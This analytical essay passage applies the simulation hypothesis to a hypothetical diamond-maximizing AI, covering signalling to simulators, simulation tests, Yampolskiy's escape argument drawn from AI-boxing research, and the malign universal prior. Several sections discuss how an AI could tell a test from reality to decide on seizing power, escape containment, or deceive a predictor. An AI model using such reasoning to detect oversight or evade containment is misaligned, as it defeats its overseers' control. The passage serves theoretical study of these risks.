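The usual argument for working on the far future is that it may contain an enormous number of minds. Tomasik assumes that most simulations of people like us are short, since long ones use more computing power. On that assumption, work on the far future achieves something only if we are in base reality. Helping in the near term works whether or not we are in a simulation, as long as the simulation includes the beings who need help.

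He measures minds in human-years of experience, adjusted for sentience. Let $N$ be the amount that an average civilisation's computers will eventually produce, $E$ the amount on Earth in the next century or two, and $P_b$ the probability that we are biological and not simulated. Future experience may be more intense and easier to control, so he multiplies its value by a factor $T$. It is also harder to affect from here, so he multiplies by a discount $D$. The ratio of long-term to short-term impact is

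$$\frac{L}{S}=\frac{P_b\,N\,T\,D}{E}$$

$N$ might be $10^{30}$ times as large as $E$ or more, which is why the far future seems so important. But $P_b$ falls as $N$ rises, because a civilisation with more computing power can run more simulations. Let $F$ be the fraction of all that future experience that belongs to detailed simulations of planets about to colonise space. With a few simplifying assumptions, the formula becomes

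$$\frac{L}{S}=\frac{T\,D}{E/N+F}\approx\frac{T\,D}{F}$$

as long as $F$ is much larger than $E/N$. The size of the future has dropped out. Tomasik guesses $T=10^4$, $D=10^{-3}$ and $F=10^{-6}$, which makes the far future $10^7$ times as important as the near term. If there were no simulations, $F$ would be zero, and with $N/E=10^{30}$ the same guesses would give $10^{31}$. The simulation argument therefore takes away 24 of the 31 zeros without reversing the ranking.

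Tomasik puts little trust in the exact result. He says $F$ could be close to 1 or below $10^{-15}$. But $F$ can't exceed 1, so with his values for $T$ and $D$ the ratio can't fall below about 10. Near-term help could be better only if future experience were less valuable than he guesses or harder to affect.

Suppose there are $n$ simulated planets for every real one, so that $1-p=1/(n+1)$. If the real universe had ten times as much carbon and ten times as many simulations, $B$ would rise tenfold and $1-p$ would fall about tenfold. Digging would be worth about the same, so the possibility that the real universe may be enormous doesn't strengthen the case for it.

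Influence is also worth less if the simulations have to share the simulators' attention. Tomasik compares the information from one simulation among many to a single response in a survey of 5,000 people. The worked example has 999 simulated planets for each real one. If the simulators set aside $10^{30}$ diamonds for all the simulations together, each can win only about $10^{27}$, and the expected value of influence falls from $10^{24}$ to $10^{21}$.

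The agent might imagine larger and larger simulators' worlds, until even a tiny $q$ gives a huge expected value. This is a version of Pascal's mugging, Yudkowsky's name for a problem in which a stranger asks for five dollars and claims that he can use powers from outside the simulation to save an astronomical number of people. Hanson suggested that the probability of having such power over $N$ people should shrink in proportion to $1/N$. Tomasik thinks the simulation argument supports something similar, because a universe with enough computing power for the stranger's offer to be real could also hold vast numbers of copies of you who are facing liars. If the chance that the offer is real is about $k/N$, for some constant $k$, then the expected number of people saved is about $k$, however large $N$ is.

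Weighing hypotheses by description length often has the same effect, but a place with unusual power might be easy to describe, which would make the penalty too small. Yudkowsky also worries that a strict penalty would be too large, because you would go on disbelieving the stranger even after he opened a fiery portal in the sky.

### Choosing for every copy at once

So far the agent has been asking which world it is probably in. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Dai proposed, it instead considers everything that runs its decision procedure, inside simulations and out, and chooses the rule that has the best total consequences if all of them follow it. It needs weights for the possible worlds and a description of what its copies do in each, but not a probability of being any particular copy.

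Suppose the agent has one copy in base reality and 999 in simulations. If all of them dig, the real copy makes $10^{30}$ diamonds and the others make nothing that counts. If all of them signal, each of the 999 has a one-in-a-million chance of winning $10^{30}$ diamonds, for an expected total of about $10^{27}$. Digging is a thousand times better, the same ratio as when the agent reasoned as a single copy. Tomasik also finds that the ratio between the far future and the near term in his problem is the same whether he reasons as a single copy or adds up the effects of all the copies.

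The agreement depends on each copy's signal having a separate effect. Suppose instead that the same simulators run all 999 copies and are as likely to respond to one message as to 999 identical ones. An agent that thinks of itself as one copy might credit its own message with the full $10^{30}$ diamonds. If every copy does this, they count the same diamonds 999 times. Or the agent might reason that the others will send the message anyway, so its own adds nothing. The updateless agent counts the response once. Signalling is then worth $10^{24}$ diamonds in total against $10^{30}$ for digging, so digging is better by a factor of a million instead of a thousand.

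The updateless agent can also choose a rule that depends on what a copy sees, such as digging until somebody outside makes contact. Hardly any real copies will see signs of contact, so the rule loses almost no diamonds in base reality. But it lets simulators change what a copy does by contacting it.

An agent without any real copies has to be more careful. If it considers every possible universe, it can nearly always find one where something unsimulated has its observations, so it has to judge how much weight that universe has. The unsimulated copies may well outweigh the simulated ones if the simplest explanation of the agent's observations doesn't involve a simulation, but they may not if the simplest explanation is that a creator spoke to the agent yesterday.

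UDT therefore doesn't settle the choice in favour of base reality, and Dai's view has changed. In 2010 he suggested that we think of ourselves as all of our copies, but that someone who thinks the unsimulated copy's decisions have the largest effects could act mostly as if it were the only one. Fifteen years later, he considered influence through his simulated copies about as important as influence on base universes.

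This is partly because he now thinks there are probably universes with far more computing power than ours, and so more simulations that contain him. He said this was only his best guess when asked why he believed it. He also came to think that simulators might have many motives. In 2010 people mostly discussed an interest in ancestors, but simulators might also want to collect philosophical ideas, study aliens or entertain themselves. They might be altruists, or they might want partners for acausal trade, in which agents who can't communicate cooperate by predicting each other.

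Dai's other two reasons concern his own situation. He has been lucky in ways that seem more likely in a simulation, which suggests more of the copies with his experiences are in simulations. He also thinks humanity is handling AI development badly, so an attempt to influence base reality is less likely to succeed.

The argument about computing power applies to the diamond maximizer as much as to Dai. So does the argument about motives, because the simulators' motives affect whether they will respond. The machine could also argue from its own remarkable success that it is probably in a simulation. But it has less reason than Dai to give up on what it can achieve if its world is base reality. If its planet is real, it already controls the planet and can keep digging, so $B$ is large and fairly secure.

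In practice, Dai's new view mostly means that he writes for possible simulators as well as people. He gives up little by doing this, because his human readers get the same text. He is doing what the agent did when it signalled for a year before digging, and his example doesn't show that anyone should give up much in base reality.

### What would the simulators have to want?

A signal can work only if the simulators have a reason to look at what the agent does and to act differently because of it. Hanson guesses at their motives from the simulations people make now, and expects some to be for research but perhaps the vast majority for entertainment. He suggests that people in a simulation should try to be entertaining, take part in pivotal events, and keep famous people happy, because a simulator might be playing one of them. If the simulators like to play God, it may also help to live in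 a way they would consider praiseworthy.

Most of this advice is meant to keep the simulation running or to stay in it, which helps people who want to go on living but is of little use to a diamond maximizer that counts only diamonds in base reality. *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* argues that people deciding whether to create simulation technologies must consider the risk that doing so gets their own world terminated. Termination would destroy no diamonds that this agent counts, so the agent would lose only its remaining chances to influence the simulators. Simulators might enjoy watching a planet turn into diamond, but it is hard to see why that would lead them to make diamonds themselves.

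*Our Reality* proposes a simulator that would take a more direct interest in the agent. This simulator is a machine like a paperclip maximizer, which is expanding through space and expects to meet other superintelligences. It simulates many civilisations to find out what sorts of superintelligence they tend to build. It can then decide how many resources to put into weapons, and perhaps begin to trade with rivals before it meets them. If its simulations often produced diamond maximizers, it might set aside some diamonds to trade with real diamond maximizers.

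The post lists several ways this could be wrong. For example, game theory might make all superintelligences predictable without simulation, or superintelligences might be so rare that they never meet. *Our Reality* also suggests that simulating an actual superintelligence would be dangerous, so the simulators would study its makers instead, and it predicts that the simulation will end or reset once humans lose control to a superintelligence. An agent that has already turned a planet into diamond is still running after that point, so it should conclude that its simulators, if it has any, probably want something other than to study its makers.

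Even if simulators of this kind run the agent, a special signal might not help, because they want to know what real diamond maximizers do, and those mostly dig for diamonds. A commenter on *Our Reality* similarly argues that a simulation is most useful to its owners if its physics matches base reality, so he would follow about the same policy whether or not he was in one.

Tomasik is also sceptical that we could do much good by helping our simulators. If they want to learn about the universe, he thinks they would do better to ask an artificial general intelligence than to simulate a world full of primates. This objection is weaker when the simulated agent is a superintelligence, since the simulators may be running it for its thoughts. If they only want to see how civilisations develop, he says it isn't clear that we should do anything in particular, and the same is true for the agent. He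 also worries that their values may be opposed to ours, but the agent would help simulators with any values if that led to diamonds being made.

### Do unknown wishes cancel out?

Suppose the agent knows nothing about what its simulators want. A signal might persuade them to make diamonds, but it might also annoy them into destroying some. In the inequality, $q$ should then be the chance of a helpful response minus the chance of an equally large harmful one. If the two chances are equal, $q$ is zero and the signal has no expected benefit, however large $G$ is.

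A commenter on Matolcsi's post objects that, without evidence about the simulators, doing what you imagine they want could bring as much harm as reward. Hanson accepts a similar condition. He says the possibility of being in a simulation has implications for what you do only to the extent that the possible simulations, on average, give reasons to act in the same way. Bostrom thinks Hanson's considerations may be sound but are quite weak, and that others partly counterbalance or outweigh them. He advises people to act, to a first approximation, as they would if they weren't in a simulation.

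Matolcsi replies that "total agnosticism" about the simulators' goals isn't enough, because all possible simulators would like us to hand power to an AI that works out what simulators tend to value and then serves those values. (His story about an oracle that favours hostile aliens depends on a similar inference.) Another commenter doubts that the AI could work out what simulators value. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to acquire computing power, so the AI could infer very little about someone's goal from the fact that they are running a simulation. Matolcsi expects a superintelligence to learn at least something about the distribution of simulators' goals, and thinks that this would be enough.

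He seems right that exact cancellation is unlikely. It would require the agent's evidence to be perfectly balanced, and an agent that has thought about it for a year will probably lean one way or the other. But a slight lean may not change what the agent does. With the stakes in the worked example, the chance of a helpful response has to exceed the chance of a harmful one by about 0.001 before the agent should give up digging. Matolcsi's proposal also shows only what simulators would like. The diamond maximizer needs them to make diamonds in return, and a simulator that already has what it wants may have no reason to do so.

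Unlike a person in the same position, the diamond maximizer may have little to lose. If the simulators weren't going to make any diamonds, they can't punish the agent by making fewer. They can switch off its world, but if they exist, that world is simulated and contains nothing the agent values. They could still destroy natural diamonds in base reality, though that would take effort. The agent would have more to fear if its simulators shared base reality with other diamond maximizers. After seeing what the simulated agent did to its planet, the simulators might destroy the real maximizers to stop them from doing the same.

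## Could the agent detect the simulation and get out of it?

A commenter on Slate Star Codex wrote that gaining control of the outer universe would be very important if we are in a simulation, but that trying to would be a massive waste if we aren't. A diamond maximizer that counts only diamonds in base reality is in the same position, so it should be willing to use some resources to test whether it is in a simulation.

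In the example where the agent is 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation, digging is worth $10^{27}$ diamonds in expectation and influencing the simulators is worth $10^{24}$. Without a test, the agent digs. With a perfect test, it can dig if the planet is real and influence the simulators if it isn't, so it gets both amounts in expectation. The test adds $10^{24}$ diamonds, an improvement of 0.1%. The agent should therefore use at most about a thousandth of its planet on the test, which is still enough to build a very large laboratory.

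In general, a perfect test adds the value of whichever plan the agent would otherwise have given up:

$$V=\min\{\,p\,q\,G,\ (1-p)\,B\,\}$$

As before, the expected value of influencing the simulators is $pqG$, and the expected value of digging is $(1-p)B$. Only $q$, the chance that the simulators respond, varies in the next table.

| Chance of a response | Better plan without a test | Expected value of that plan | What a perfect test adds |
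|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | Dig | $10^{27}$ | $10^{24}$ (0.1%) |
| 1 in 1,000 | Almost a tie | $10^{27}$ | $10^{27}$ (100%) |
| 1 in 10 | Influence | $10^{29}$ | $10^{27}$ (1%) |

Testing is most valuable when the two plans are about equally good. In the first row, it would be more valuable if the simulators had more diamonds to offer or the planet had fewer. It has almost no value to an agent that is already nearly certain whether it is in a simulation.

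These figures assume that the agent has to choose one plan. If it can signal for a year and then dig for a billion years, it gets nearly all of both amounts without knowing which kind of world it is in. The test then saves it only the year of signalling, which is worth about $10^{18}$ diamonds. So a test is worth much only if influencing the simulators takes a lot of time or resources.

Any real test would also miss some simulations. Suppose a test detects 90% of them and never gives a false alarm. An agent that would otherwise dig gets 90% of the benefit, because it tries to influence the simulators whenever the test detects a simulation. But an agent in the last row of the table, which would try to influence the simulators without the test, gets no benefit. If the test detects nothing, this agent's credence in a simulation falls only to about 99%, and influence is still ten times better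 than digging. The test would have to detect more than 99% of simulations before a negative result could make digging the better choice for this agent.

### Recognising base reality

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares thinks a capable mind would recognise base reality when it got there. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, a page on the website for his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues this in reply to a proposal for controlling AI. The proposal is to train an AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat this a few times. When the AI finally reached the real world, it might suspect another simulation and would then decide not to seize power in case its real creators were watching.

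The page lists several signs that distinguish reality from a simulation. Reality is large and detailed enough to explain how the AI came to exist. Evolved primates in a universe with our physics could plausibly build an AI, but nothing in the laws of the computer game Minecraft could produce one. Reality also contains far more computing power than the AI needs to run, and its laws are simple enough to look like those of a complete world instead of a game with an AI attached.

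Another sign is how the world reacts to the AI. Suppose it uses superhuman intelligence to make a trade on the stock market, and people make a billion trades in response over the next day. The operators could easily fake a billion dumb trades, but they would find it very hard to fake a billion intelligent responses to a superintelligent move.

A diamond maximizer could look for the same signs. Its planet might contain fossils of its makers' ancestors and the remains of the laboratory where they built it. These would be good evidence that it isn't in a small sandbox set up by its makers. They would be much weaker evidence that it isn't in a simulation of a whole history, run by simulators with enough computing power, because such a simulation would also contain fossils, a laboratory and intelligent traders.

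If Anyone Builds It concedes in a footnote that a superintelligence might worry a little about a larger simulation, run by more advanced beings outside the real universe. It adds that the AI has no particular reason to think these beings care what it does to humans. This is relevant to the page's question of whether the AI would spare us. For the diamond maximizer, the simulators' indifference would make $q$ smaller without changing $p$.

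The signs should reduce $p$ more if more of it came from crude simulations. If $p$ was 99.9% and half of it came from crude simulations, ruling them out would lower it to 99.8%. If 99% of it did, $p$ would fall to about 91%. Crude simulations presumably take less computing power, so there may be more of them. But Bostrom's argument counts only simulated people who can't tell their experience from that of unsimulated people, so it never relied on simulations that fossils would rule out.

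The agent also has to trust its memory of having looked. Simulators who can edit its mind could give it a memory of fossils that they never simulated. It could partly protect itself by doing a calculation that is hard to carry out but easy to check, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. A correct answer shows that the calculation was done, but a powerful enough computer outside the simulation could have done it. If the simulators can also edit the agent's judgement that the answer is correct, the agent can't be sure that the calculation was done at all.

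### What experiments could show

The philosopher Preston Greene describes a more direct test in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*. The physicists Silas Beane, Zohreh Davoudi and Martin Savage suggested that simulators with finite computers would have to divide space and time into a grid, which might leave a trace in the spectrum of high-energy cosmic rays. They thought current technology might be enough to find this trace if we live in an early, low-grade simulation.

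If the experiment found nothing unusual, we would learn very little, because many simulations would leave no such trace. Greene thinks no experiment could show that we aren't in a simulation, since everything we observe in a simulation is part of its programming. In 2017, Ringel and Kovrizhin showed that ordinary computers can't quickly simulate certain quantum systems, and some news articles reported this as proof that we don't live in a simulation. Greene replies that the simulators may not need to simulate those systems, as long as they can simulate what we observe.

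He thinks finding an abnormality, on the other hand, would prove that we are in a simulation, because we would either be accurately observing a world that isn't base reality or seeing an illusion created by the programming. But this leaves out the possibility that base reality has a feature nobody expected, such as space that really is a grid. AIXI-atomic made this mistake when it took quantum interference as a sign that its surroundings were simulated.

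In *Hacking the Simulation*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2022) comes close to the same inference. He says that the simulation hypothesis is arguably the best interpretation of quantum experiments, and that their strange results make sense as glitches in the simulators' hardware or software. A diamond maximizer should first ask whether unfamiliar but simple physics would explain the same results. Quantum theory does this well, so its strangeness is weak evidence of a simulation.

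Simulators could also fake the results. When Greene warned against such experiments in the *New York Times*, Slate Star Codex replied that a monitor able to notice our discovery would probably read the *New York Times* too. It would know about the experiments in advance and could correct the flaw or make the instruments report the wrong data. The simulators would presumably also have run other worlds that reached the same stage, so they would have had many chances to prepare.

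If the simulators are this attentive, the agent learns almost nothing from failing to find a flaw. If it does find a real one, the simulators either missed it or chose not to hide it. If they missed it, they may also miss the agent's signals, but they may have missed other flaws that the agent can use. If they left it on purpose, they may be willing to talk to the agent.

### Would a successful test end the simulation?

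Greene thinks that an experiment could be dangerous because it might succeed. He compares it to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. You get weak evidence that the gun is empty if it doesn't fire, but the only way to prove that it is loaded is to die. This is a bad way to investigate unless the weak evidence is extremely valuable.

The danger depends on why the simulators run our world. Greene imagines researchers who want to know what would have happened if some part of their history had gone differently. To find out what caused the First World War, for example, they would run a great many simulations with different starting conditions and look for trends. If a simulated population discovered that it was simulated and changed course as a result, it would no longer provide useful data about unsimulated people. The researchers could repair the simulation, but a large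 repair might also make the data useless, and programmers today usually find it simpler to stop a faulty program and restart it. The discovery would not ruin the data if the simulators wanted to know what people do when they find out that they are in a simulation.

Greene doesn't claim to know that this would happen. He relies on the principle that running an experiment is irrational unless it is exceedingly unlikely to destroy us. If physicists had found even a 0.001% chance that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a giant implosion, he says, the benefits would have had to be extreme for the research to continue. People often tell him that this is Pascal's wager. He answers that Pascal relied on an infinite reward, whereas his own argument needs only a large finite loss. He adds that anyone who gives the simulation hypothesis zero probability has no reason to run the experiment anyway.

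The reply that the simulators could fake the results is stronger than it may seem. Greene worries that repairs would make a simulation less like the simulators' own history, but if they live in base reality, the experiment would find no flaw there. Faking a null result would therefore make the simulation more like the history they want to study. They could also restore a backup, as a commenter on Slate Star Codex suggested, although this might not help people born after the backup was made. Another commenter compared the simulator to a graduate student who runs thousands of simulations and looks at the output a day or two later. Such a simulator would not see a discovery until the simulation had ended.

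The simulators would end the world because of an experiment only if they noticed the result, objected to it and found termination easier than a correction. This could happen, but other kinds of simulators would behave differently. *Testing the Simulation Hypothesis* (Edge, 2024) says that the fear of shutdown applies only to some versions of the hypothesis. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019) asks which kind of simulation we are most likely to be in before it assesses the risk.

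Ending the simulation destroys no diamonds that the diamond maximizer counts, but if a successful test ends the simulation immediately, the test is worthless to the agent because it can't use the result. If the agent plans to both signal the simulators and run the test, it should signal first. Signalling is also less likely than testing to spoil the simulators' data. Greene points out that people in base reality would develop the same theories about simulations as simulated people do. Similarly, a diamond maximizer in base reality with the same doubts would signal for a year, but it would never find evidence that it was in a simulation.

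Greene sees a second danger in building simulations of our own, since each nested simulation uses the simulators' computing power. He imagines a computer scientist, Margaret, who has written a program that simulates millions of versions of her past life. The program ends any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run the same program. Running the program is worth 1 to Margaret if she is in base reality and −1 if she is in a simulation, and not running it is worth 0.

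The simulated Margarets have the same reasons for their decisions as the real one, so if she decides to run the program, the real Margaret probably runs it too. In that case there are millions of simulated Margarets, and she is probably one of them. If she decides against it, she is probably real. Under evidential decision theory, where you judge an action by what you should expect if you learn that you have taken it, she should therefore not run it. The choice is harder under causal decision theory, where you judge an action by its effects, because running the program looks more dangerous as she becomes more certain that she will run it, and safer as she becomes more certain that she won't. Greene thinks our situation may be similar, which would give us a reason to avoid simulating our ancestors and to believe we are in base reality.

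A diamond maximizer would replace the −1 with something close to 0. If simulating agents like itself would help it make diamonds in base reality, the fear of termination would hardly discourage it from doing so, and it should expect other diamond maximizers to reason the same way. It would therefore lack Margaret's reason for thinking she is real, and its own willingness to run simulations would be some evidence that it is inside one.

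### Yampolskiy's argument for escape

Yampolskiy asks whether intelligent agents in a simulation could break out of it. He gives many motives for trying. For example, base reality would contain more computing power and real knowledge about who made us, and reaching it might protect us from a shutdown. He concludes that escape should be a convergent instrumental goal, one that helps achieve almost any final goal.

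This fits the diamond maximizer well, but other goals provide much weaker reasons to escape. For example, an agent that wants pictures of diamonds can get them inside the simulation. Yampolskiy also says that people who take the simulation hypothesis seriously should think about escaping just as seriously. But the chance of escaping also matters, and he acknowledges that it is probably much lower than the chance that we are in a simulation.

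The agent could get out by using a flaw in the simulation or by persuading someone outside to help. Yampolskiy expects persuasion to be easiest in principle, although we don't know the simulators' language or have any device for talking to them. How hard it is to use a flaw would depend on the simulation's purpose. He expects good security in a simulation designed to contain or test dangerous agents, and less in one made for entertainment or research. A diamond maximizer may therefore face good security, because someone might want to contain it.

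He quotes a story from a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec that combines both methods. Intelligent beings called Cellticks evolve in an enormous Game of Life that a programmer named Newway runs on his computer. The computer overheats and occasionally changes a cell that it shouldn't. The Cellticks study these errors, realize that there is an outside world, work out part of the machine's design, and eventually arrange the cells on Newway's screen into a message asking him to write back. He does, and they become friends, so he lets them move out of the Game of Life and run directly on his computer, then gives them cameras and a body with wheels.

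Yampolskiy's other examples from fiction tend to give the simulated side an advantage. In a 2008 story by Yudkowsky, the simulators are much less intelligent than the people they simulate, who have millions of years to plan between messages. In another 2008 story, by Greg Egan, the simulated beings think so fast that their creator can't follow how they use the laboratory he has given them. The stories show that we can imagine an escape without contradiction, but they aren't evidence of how likely one is when the simulators are smarter, faster or uninterested.

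### From AI boxes to simulations

Yampolskiy bases his main argument on research into AI boxing, which means confining an AI so that it can't affect the world except in ways its makers allow. He reads this work as showing that nobody can contain an advanced AI forever. He sees no fundamental difference between an AI leaving its box and people leaving a simulation, so he concludes that escape should be possible, at least with the help of a superintelligent AI. He repeats the argument in his 2023 journal article, *How to Escape From the Simulation*.

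The contrapositive is that if nobody can escape from the simulation, then it must be possible to contain an AI. This may not help anyone who wants a safe AI, because an AI that can't leave our simulation would still be in the same universe as us.

The argument is valid if the premise is that every box fails against a sufficiently capable agent. But the research on boxing supports, at most, the claim that people can't permanently contain an AI much smarter than they are. Calum Chace, in *Roman Yampolskiy*, objects that the comparison probably fails because the AI would be smarter than us, whereas we are presumably much less smart than our simulators. Yampolskiy raises the same possibility. He also says that escape may be possible from a particular simulation but not from an arbitrary one, which is a considerably weaker conclusion.

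If smarter beings can contain less intelligent ones but not the other way around, we might be unable either to escape our simulators or to contain our own AI. Yampolskiy's claim that we must be able to do one of these would then be false, unless "containing an AI" includes trapping it in the universe with us. He answers that a superintelligent AI could eventually become more capable than the simulators, especially if they designed their security with humans in mind. A diamond maximizer might be such an AI, but the simulators control how much computing power it gets, and they may have expected somebody to build it.

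The argument also leaves out why people put an AI in a box. They usually want answers from it, and every answer gives it an opportunity to influence them, so they can't remove the risk without losing the benefit. A simulation doesn't need outputs. If it has none and nobody looks at it, its inhabitants can't persuade anyone, however clever they are. It isn't obvious why somebody would run such a simulation, though they might do it for the sake of the people inside.

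Chace notes that the inhabitants have an advantage because they need to succeed only once, while the simulators have to prevent every escape. If each attempt had an independent one-in-a-million chance of working, a million attempts would have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success. But Chace adds that the simulators might rewind the universe to before the attempt, and the inhabitants would then forget it. If the simulation runs exactly as before, they will make the same attempt and fail again, so the repetition doesn't improve their chances. Before restarting, the simulators can also fix any flaw that the attempt revealed.

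Rewinding the simulation doesn't undo effects outside it. If the agent has persuaded an operator to make diamonds, the operator will still remember the idea after restoring the backup.

We can't learn much from the fact that nothing has worked so far. Yampolskiy lists things that have had no visible effect, including prayer, Bitcoin mining and publishing papers about the simulation hypothesis. We would expect this if there were no simulators, if they weren't watching, or if they didn't care. He adds that the simulators might have shut down the simulation, improved its security and restarted it without our noticing.

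### Does the agent need to leave?

Yampolskiy describes escape in stages. The agents first suspect that they are in a simulation, then find a flaw, learn about the outside, communicate with the simulators and move their minds into the outside world. In the final stage, they may also control that world and the simulators. His example of a mind in a new body is a project that copied the wiring of a worm's 302 neurons into a Lego robot, which could then move around.

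Nothing physical left the worm. Similarly, a program leaves a simulation when a computer outside runs a copy of it, and the original may keep running inside. The diamond maximizer has no reason to care whether the copy is really itself, as a person might, because its score is the same whether the diamonds come from its copy, a different machine that the simulators build, or the simulators themselves.

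The agent therefore needs to have an effect outside the simulation that leads to diamonds, but it doesn't need to escape. It can easily have some effect outside, because every simulation that runs on a physical computer presumably uses energy and produces heat. Yampolskiy notes that demanding calculations would increase both, though heat alone doesn't make diamonds.

A very small effect could be enough. Suppose that when the simulation ends, the simulators check only whether the agent turned its planet into diamond. The agent can then send them only one bit, a yes or no, which is too little to transmit a copy of itself if its program is a billion bits long. But suppose the simulators are using the answer to decide whether to build a diamond mine in their own world. If the agent knows which answer favours the mine, it can give that answer and get its diamonds without anyone contacting it.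 If it doesn't know, it has at best an even chance of giving the right answer, and a larger channel would be useful mainly for finding out what the simulators will do with the answer.

An agent that gets a copy of itself out can't be sure the copy has reached base reality. Yampolskiy points out that escaping a nested simulation might only lead to another simulation, and that it may be impossible to tell this from a complete escape. If the chance of escaping each level is one in a million, the chance of escaping two is one in a trillion. The copy would find carbon in the simulators' world and again have to decide whether to mine it.

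## How could simulators change what the agent predicts?

Simulators could also influence the agent, perhaps without contacting it or even simulating it. The agent chooses actions by forecasting their results, and its forecasts have to allow for the chance that it is in a simulation. Suppose some simulators make good things happen in their simulations whenever an agent does what they want. An agent that thinks it is probably in one of those simulations will forecast good results from doing what the simulators want. An agent in base reality that reasons the same way will make the same forecast, even though no simulator is there to produce those results.

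Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 essay that predictions from the universal prior are open to this kind of influence. This is called the malign prior argument, and Mark Xu explains it with examples in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

### The malign prior argument

Imagine a user who has recorded a long string of bits from a camera and wants to know what comes next. The user has enough computing power to apply the universal prior. The argument has five steps:

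1. Some short programs compute whole universes. The rules of the Game of Life, for example, take only a few bytes.
2. Life evolves in some of these universes. Given enough time, agents with aims spread and control much of what happens there.
3. Some of these agents discover that their physics is simple, so a short program can compute their universe. They realise that what they do affects the universal prior, and that users in other universes may rely on it.
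4. The agents choose a part of their universe that a short program might read as its output. They write a string there that matches what some user has recorded so far, so the user keeps that program as a hypothesis.
5. When the user faces an important decision, the agents write whatever continuation will lead the user to do what they want.

The agents have to simulate the user's world to know what the user has recorded. The user now has the hypothesis that its camera data come from their simulation, so from its point of view the agents are possible simulators.

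The program consists of the laws of a universe, a starting state and a rule for reading the output. The agents and their plan to deceive appear only when the program runs, so the plan doesn't make the program longer.

Xu gives an example in which we are the agents. The universal prior includes a program that computes our universe and, starting in 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. By adding and removing iron, we could make it print whatever we liked. If we knew what a user in another universe had recorded, we could make the program print the same string, followed by a false prediction. This program is too complicated to have much weight, so we would do better to look for a part of our universe that is easier to describe.

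If the agents make a false prediction and the camera records something else, the user discards the program, and they can't influence the user through it again. They should therefore save the deception for a decision that matters to them. The user may already have acted by the time it notices the error. In a comment on Xu's post, Christiano says that the problem can arise if the user can't get feedback on some important decisions and the agents can recognise those decisions. He thinks the malignness of the prior wouldn't matter much if the user always got feedback in time to recover.

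### Why a roundabout program could be shorter

The best explanation of a camera's data could involve another universe, because a detour can shorten a program. Xu illustrates this with python^10, an invented programming language that works like Python, except that the programmer has to type every letter and digit of a command ten times. Python's "exec" command runs any text as a program, so a programmer can write "exec" in the long form, which takes 40 characters, and give it the rest of the program as ordinary text. A program with 100 letters then takes about 140 characters instead of 1,000.

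Nearly every short program in python^10 therefore works by running ordinary Python code. If the designer had given python^10 a security feature that Python lacks, the shortest programs would not have it. Similarly, the shortest program that predicts a camera's output might work by simulating a universe whose inhabitants have their own reasons for predicting that output.

Xu compares four programs that could predict what a person types next. The first simulates the person and their surroundings, the second simulates the Earth, the third simulates our universe from the beginning, and the fourth simulates a different universe where someone has a reason to simulate ours. The universal prior doesn't depend on how long a program runs, so simulating the whole universe may be simpler than simulating one room, because the universe has a simpler starting state. But the program then needs instructions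 for finding the person's typing in all that space and time, and those may be long.

A camera is hard to find for the same reason. Physics doesn't single out cameras, so the program has to specify where the camera is, how it moves, and how it turns light into bits. The simulators can choose an output that is much easier to describe, which in the Game of Life might be a single cell that the program reads at regular intervals. Xu suggests that agents there would try to control regions near the cells that were alive at the start, because these are simpler to specify than other places. The simulators could also write the same string in many places at once. The user discards programs that read any other string, so the simulators only need some short program to read a place they control. Critics doubt that the simulators could choose these places well, since they can't see what the program outputs.

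Xu also estimates how much information it would take to specify such a universe. In one programming language, the rules of the Game of Life take 6 bytes. He guesses that 8 bytes would be enough for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and 2 for the rule that reads the output. The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, though he allows anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes. He thinks the user's observations would contain at least a million bytes of information by the time the user makes an important decision with the universal prior. Even a 1,000-byte description of a universe would be only a thousandth as long as a program of that size.

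The estimate suggests that such a universe could easily fit inside a program that predicts the user's data. But the simulators' program may not be shorter than the true one, because the user's own universe may be just as easy to describe. A program that is only 100 bytes longer than another has a weight smaller by a factor of $2^{800}$, so we need to compare the total length of each program, including the part that leads to the camera's data.

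### The anthropic update

The simulators may be able to specify the camera's data in fewer bits because they know what sort of data to look for. They know that somebody is using the string to make an important decision with the universal prior. The prior doesn't include this information, so it gives a string from a camera no special treatment over a string of measurements from inside a star. Using the extra knowledge to narrow down which string it could be is called the anthropic update.

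Suppose a universe contains $10^{24}$ places where a recording could start, and a million of them have a machine that is about to make an important decision with the universal prior. Picking out one of the $10^{24}$ places takes about 80 bits, but picking out one of the million machines takes only about 20. Simulators who consider only those machines therefore save about 60 bits.

The true program could save the same 60 bits if it contained an instruction to consider only machines that make important decisions with the universal prior. But the instruction would have to define an important decision in the programming language, and the definition might take more than 60 bits. The simulators' program doesn't need to include a definition, because the simulators can work out for themselves what counts as an important decision. It does have to describe a universe for them to live in, though, and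 one of the main points of dispute is whether that description takes fewer bits than the instruction.

The simulators also learn something from the update about the user's choice of universal computer, which affects how much weight the user gives to their universe. In a passage from Christiano's essay quoted in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the simulators search for users whose version of the prior puts a lot of weight on the simulators' universe. They divide their attention among these users according to how important each one is to them and how much weight its prior gives them.

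Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable computer. By ignoring the rest, the simulators can give these universes a million to a billion times as much weight, which is equivalent to shortening their program by about 20 to 30 bits. He also guesses that one decision in a thousand is important enough to interest them, which saves another 10 bits. He isn't confident in these figures, but they show how the argument can work even if the simulators' universe takes a few dozen more bits to describe than the user's, as long as the anthropic update saves at least as many.

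### Predictoria and Adversaria

In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth, who worked with Hutter on giving AIXI other utility functions, explains why he now takes the argument more seriously. He at first rejected it because he thought that simulators would also have to specify the user's planet, so they would save nothing. In his explanation, someone uses the universal prior in a universe he calls Predictoria. The inhabitants of another universe, Adversaria, want to influence what happens in Predictoria, so they run simulations of it and change what happens in them after important decisions.

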